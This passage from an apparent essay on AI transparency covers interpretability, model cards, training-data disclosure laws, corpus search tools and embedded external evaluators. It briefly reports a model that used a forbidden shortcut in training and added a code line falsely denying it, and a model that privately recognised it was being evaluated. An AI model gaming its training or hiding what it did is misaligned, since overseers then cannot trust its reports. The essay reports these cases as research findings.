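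They also argue that a short description leaves out the unusual cases, where a system is most likely to be dangerous. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

The essay supports this with examples of disappointing results. Researchers thought they had found what one neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern disappeared when they used different text. A study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find neurons involved in one task, and these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the method did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful requests.

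The argument about length is weaker for a single behaviour. One sentence can explain how a small model counts brackets, and that explanation correctly predicted an unusual case. It is unknown whether such a short explanation would be adequate for a large model's decision about two medicines. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

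Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the field had produced almost nothing of value was harsh in May 2025, and it is harder to defend now that a description of Claude's internal states has led researchers to find faulty training data. But that success also supports their advice to study patterns across many neurons before individual parts, because a natural language autoencoder describes the state of a whole layer without identifying any neurons or connections.

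Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In an essay, he hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. He thinks interpretability could help where the law requires explanations, and could help scientists understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins.

Many researchers in this area have narrower aims. Gao and colleagues suggest using a sparse model to explain how a larger one handles one important matter, such as deception. Bazzani and Mossing test whether descriptions help with particular auditing tasks, such as catching a model that made up a fact after a tool failed. *Would this change your answer?* found that such tools help investigators discover what a narrow round of extra training taught a model.

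An audit that finds a problem is more informative than one that finds nothing. Suppose 10 percent of models have a certain hidden fault, and a method detects it in a quarter of those models. If the method finds nothing, the chance that a model has the fault falls only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about circuit tracing, which they think would very probably miss some important problems.

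### What reaches the public

Hardly anyone outside the field can use these results directly. Lindsey and colleagues found their raw diagrams of little use without special software. Even with it, a trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand how the model handles one prompt, and longer to check the result. Users can benefit without reading the results, as they did when Anthropic's researchers traced the unexpected Russian answers to bad data. But they have to trust the researchers or independent assessors to report the findings accurately.

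Most people therefore learn about the findings from summaries, which tend to make bolder claims. Šekrst and Geld describe how Anthropic announced natural language autoencoders as a way of "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and news sites then reported that the method revealed what AI models really think. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, has a section on what Claude thinks but does not say. Even a generally cautious article in Quanta Magazine compares moving numbers from one run of a model to another with "copying and pasting mental states".

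Šekrst and Geld blame the announcement for this language and consider the technical paper careful. But the paper's abstract describes cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, so some of the language came from the researchers. The announcement warned that descriptions can be wrong, and that claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text it has read. A reader who misses the warning may mistake a description for the model's own admission. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could also take the absence of worrying descriptions as proof that a model is safe.

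In 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public chat with a version of Claude in which it had amplified the feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Users could see that researchers had found something real inside the model, but not how much of the model remained unexplained.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether findings like these change how much ordinary people trust AI. Atakishiyev and colleagues review both interpretability and explanations of single answers, and suggest that explanations might foster trust, but they do not measure how people react to research on a model's internals. Such research could raise or lower trust. People who hear that scientists can read a model's thoughts may assume the scientists have it under control, but hearing that Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden shortcut in training, and added a line to its code declaring that it had not, may make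 them trust it less.

Researchers could test this by giving one group a news story about the model planning a rhyme, another a story about the model wrongly describing how it did addition, and a third no story. All three groups would then see a chatbot's answers, some right and some wrong, and decide which to accept.

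## Disclosing training data and model facts

Few readers can check the research behind a news story about a model's internals. Other facts about a model need no research because the developer already knows them. Outsiders can only estimate the size of GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could state it in one sentence. It could also list the sources of the model's training data.

Disclosure ends secrecy but doesn't make a network smaller or simpler, as Kimi K3's public parameters and Olmo's public corpus show. Disclosure could still affect the last step in how size leads to overtrust, if facts about a model help people decide how far to trust it.

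### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The people who made the dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who maintains it. A datasheet for the 26-parameter rain network might show that every reading came from one coastal weather station between April and September. Someone in the mountains in January would have good reason to ignore the forecast, without knowing anything about hidden units.

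A model card does the same for a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it soon afterwards as a one- or two-page document covering who built the model, its intended uses, its data and its test results. They asked developers to break the results down by group or condition, because an average can hide a weakness. If the rain network is right on 90 percent of days overall but only 60 percent of snowy ones, the card should give both figures.

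System cards are much longer and cover a whole product, including the filters and tools around the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has about 120 pages, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has more than 200. At 400 words a page, 200 pages would take over five hours to read. Much of the text describes tests for dangerous abilities, deception and resistance to misuse.

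These documents are useful to specialists. A researcher can see which risks a developer tested for and repeat some of the tests, and a journalist can compare one release with the last. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is reliable about drug interactions will more likely find a score on a general medical benchmark than a specific answer. The developer also chooses which results to include.

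### Showing people the data

Gebru's datasheets were for people who build AI systems. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) rewrote them for everyone else as short answers to questions about how developers collected the data, whom it describes and what is wrong with it. They interviewed 17 people about an early version, then tested a revised version with another 27.

The 27 participants read about four imaginary systems. One recommended bail decisions, one recognised facial expressions, one assessed university applications and one identified speakers by voice. The explanations showed small, unbalanced samples and known problems for the first two systems, while the data for the other two looked reasonably good. On a scale from 6 to 42, the median trust score was 26.5 for the systems with flawed data and 31 for the others.

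That is the right direction, but the comparison is weak because only the bail and facial-expression systems had flawed data, and people may distrust those systems regardless of their data. No group rated the systems without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the explanations raised or lowered trust overall.

The interviews are more informative. Twenty-two of the 27 participants said their trust depended on what the explanation contained. One considered a 3.7 percent error rate unacceptable for facial recognition and gave the developers credit only for admitting it. The other five trusted the systems more just because someone had provided an explanation. That is a poor reason, since a developer can be open about bad data. Another participant had imagined that a clever algorithm processed the data and lost confidence on learning that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had done it,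 though they may well have done it better than an algorithm would.

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) ran a larger experiment with 430 randomly assigned participants. Participants saw a website for a system that supposedly read emotions from faces, trained on nearly 10,000 labelled photographs. Half of them saw a sample in which every label was correct. The other half saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong, with happy faces marked as sad and sad faces marked as happy. After rating how credible the training data seemed, some participants saw the system classify two white and two Black faces. It either got all four right or got only the white faces right.

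Correct labels made the data seem far more credible. The table shows how this perceived credibility related to people's belief that the system was competent and reliable, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people saw the system do | Data seemed less credible | Data seemed more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.37 | 5.62 |
| Classify all four faces correctly | 4.61 | 5.75 |
| Classify only the white faces correctly | 3.53 | 3.66 |

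People who had seen the biased results no longer thought the system more competent when they found its data credible. But those who found the data credible still felt warmer towards the system and were more willing to act on its advice. By making the data seem more credible, the better labels raised this willingness by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points among people who saw biased results, and by 2.3 to 3.0 points among those who saw no results.

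Chen and Sundar worry that this is overtrust. They also suggest a less worrying explanation, that people who had seen only four faces may have thought the two mistakes were isolated. Willingness was also self-reported in a questionnaire, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

In both studies, people responded to the quality of the data, so the information did more than reassure them. People with no other evidence are sensible to expect more from a system with accurate labels. Once they can see the system's results, label accuracy should matter much less, but it still considerably affected their willingness to act. Neither study tested whether knowing about the data helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

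A sample of labels can also mislead. Even if a tenth of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a random sample of eight will contain no mistakes 43 percent of the time, and a developer who picks the sample can choose only correct ones. The method suits photographs of faces, which anyone can check at a glance. I doubt it would work for a chatbot, because a reader could learn almost nothing about a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from a handful of pages.

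### Searching a corpus for the words of an answer

If the developer releases the corpus, a reader can search it instead of sampling it. A search engine called infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues published in 2024, counts how often any phrase occurs in trillions of tokens, usually in a fraction of a second. It relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that start there. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the list is:

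1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other in the list. To count "the", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, which are entries 5 and 6, so the count is two. It finds each of these entries by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, as a person does with a printed dictionary. For a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, 43 halvings are enough to find each one.

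A user of infini-gram has to choose the phrase. OLMoTrace, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its Olmo models, starts from the model's answer and works in four steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the least ordinary ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together how common each token is. Four tokens that each make up 1 percent of the corpus score one in 100 million, and four that each make up 0.01 percent score one in 10 quadrillion, so the second stretch ranks as much rarer.
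3. It retrieves up to ten passages from the training data for each stretch.
4. It ranks the passages by how much they have in common with the whole conversation.

The user sees the answer with the matching stretches highlighted and can click on one to read the passages. All this takes a few seconds.

A match proves that the words were in the corpus, which a user of a closed model can't establish, but not that the model got its answer from that passage. Suppose a chatbot advises letting candle wax harden before scraping it off the bagpipes, and the tool finds the same words in three forum posts about tablecloths. Thousands of other pages may give the same advice in different words, which the search misses. If the developers deleted the three posts and retrained the model, it might well answer in exactly the same way. Retraining would settle the matter, but it would cost as much as the original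 training.

The reverse mistake is just as easy, because an answer with no matches may still paraphrase a single web page. OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating the matched passages as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. If a chatbot repeats a popular myth, the tool will find many pages that repeat it too. Users may overlook the warning, since in Ding and colleagues' experiment even random citations made people trust a chatbot's answers more. I know of no experiment on whether OLMoTrace helps people judge when to rely on an answer.

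### What the law requires

Most developers keep their training data private, and lawmakers have required only summaries of it. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

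The Commission's template, from July 2025, has three parts. The first covers the provider, the model and the rough size and type of the data. The second lists sources: large public datasets by name, licensed data, web pages, user data and text from other AI models. For web pages, the company must name its crawlers (the programs that collected the pages) and list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. The third part describes how the company respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

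The template gives readers less information than its headings suggest. For text, it offers three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Llama 3.1, with 15 trillion tokens, and the larger DeepSeek model, with 33 trillion, both fall in the top band. Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion, would share the middle band with a model trained on 2 billion. The list of domains is more useful, especially to a publisher who wants to know whether a company took its articles. But if a crawl covered 10 million domains, the list would name 1 million of them and would not identify individual pages.

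California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system that Californians can use and that was released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected it, and whether some of it is synthetic. Developers may give the number of data points as a range, and they don't have to list domains.

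Both laws mainly serve people with a stake in the data, such as authors and people whose personal details it contains. Neither requires a company to explain how its data affects its model's accuracy. A patient could learn from a summary that the training data included medical websites, but not whether the model learned correctly from them.

### One summary, graded

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, shows how little a summary of training data can contain. It names three kinds of source: publicly available information on the internet, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. It also says that OpenAI filters the data rigorously to maintain quality.

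Readers can learn from this that people's conversations may become training data. The rest would be true of nearly any commercial chatbot, so it gives no reason to trust this one more or less than another. OpenAI scored on only one of 20 questions about data in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It earned the point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the data, its mix of languages or the share that came from news, code or social media. Stanford CRFM would have accepted a size rounded to one significant figure, such as 4 trillion tokens.

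The index's December 2025 edition has 100 questions, which also cover computing power, risks and use. OpenAI scored 35 overall, below the average of about 41 for the 13 developers. IBM came first with 95, Anthropic scored 46 and Google 41, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, but Stanford has since changed the questions and the list of companies, so developers may not have become that much more secretive.

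These scores measure openness, not quality. IBM's 95 does not mean that its models give more right answers than OpenAI's. Reading it that way would repeat the mistake of the five participants who trusted a system because it came with an explanation.

### Outsiders who look on the public's behalf

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some of what the company knows could help malicious people, and that some of it is commercially sensitive, including details of computing power and training. The company's alternative is to let outsiders inspect this information and publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust the inspectors, much as investors trust an auditor who has seen a company's books.

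These inspectors need to get inside the company early. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during training or while staff are using the model internally. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

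In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. The terms of these arrangements differ.

| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on publication |
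|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, similar to employees | Anthropic can't veto conclusions but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only internally |

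*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that METR is not subject to a veto, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasizes the redactions more. METR's first results support both accounts. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But the evaluators had also seen a private version of the report, and they thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, a judgment that a company with full control over the text might have preferred to omit.

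On the same day, METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot weigh most of its reasons. The loss is more serious because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

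OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and says she thinks only two of the four can really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

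The new terms are still better than the old ones. Sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI now cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see the material withheld from the public.

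Readers who have to take conclusions on trust need to know who funded the work. Transluce is taking money from OpenAI only to cover computing, equipment and desks. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations. In it, Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

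Even inspectors with access to a training corpus cannot read all of it, so they will have to rely on samples and software, as the developers do.
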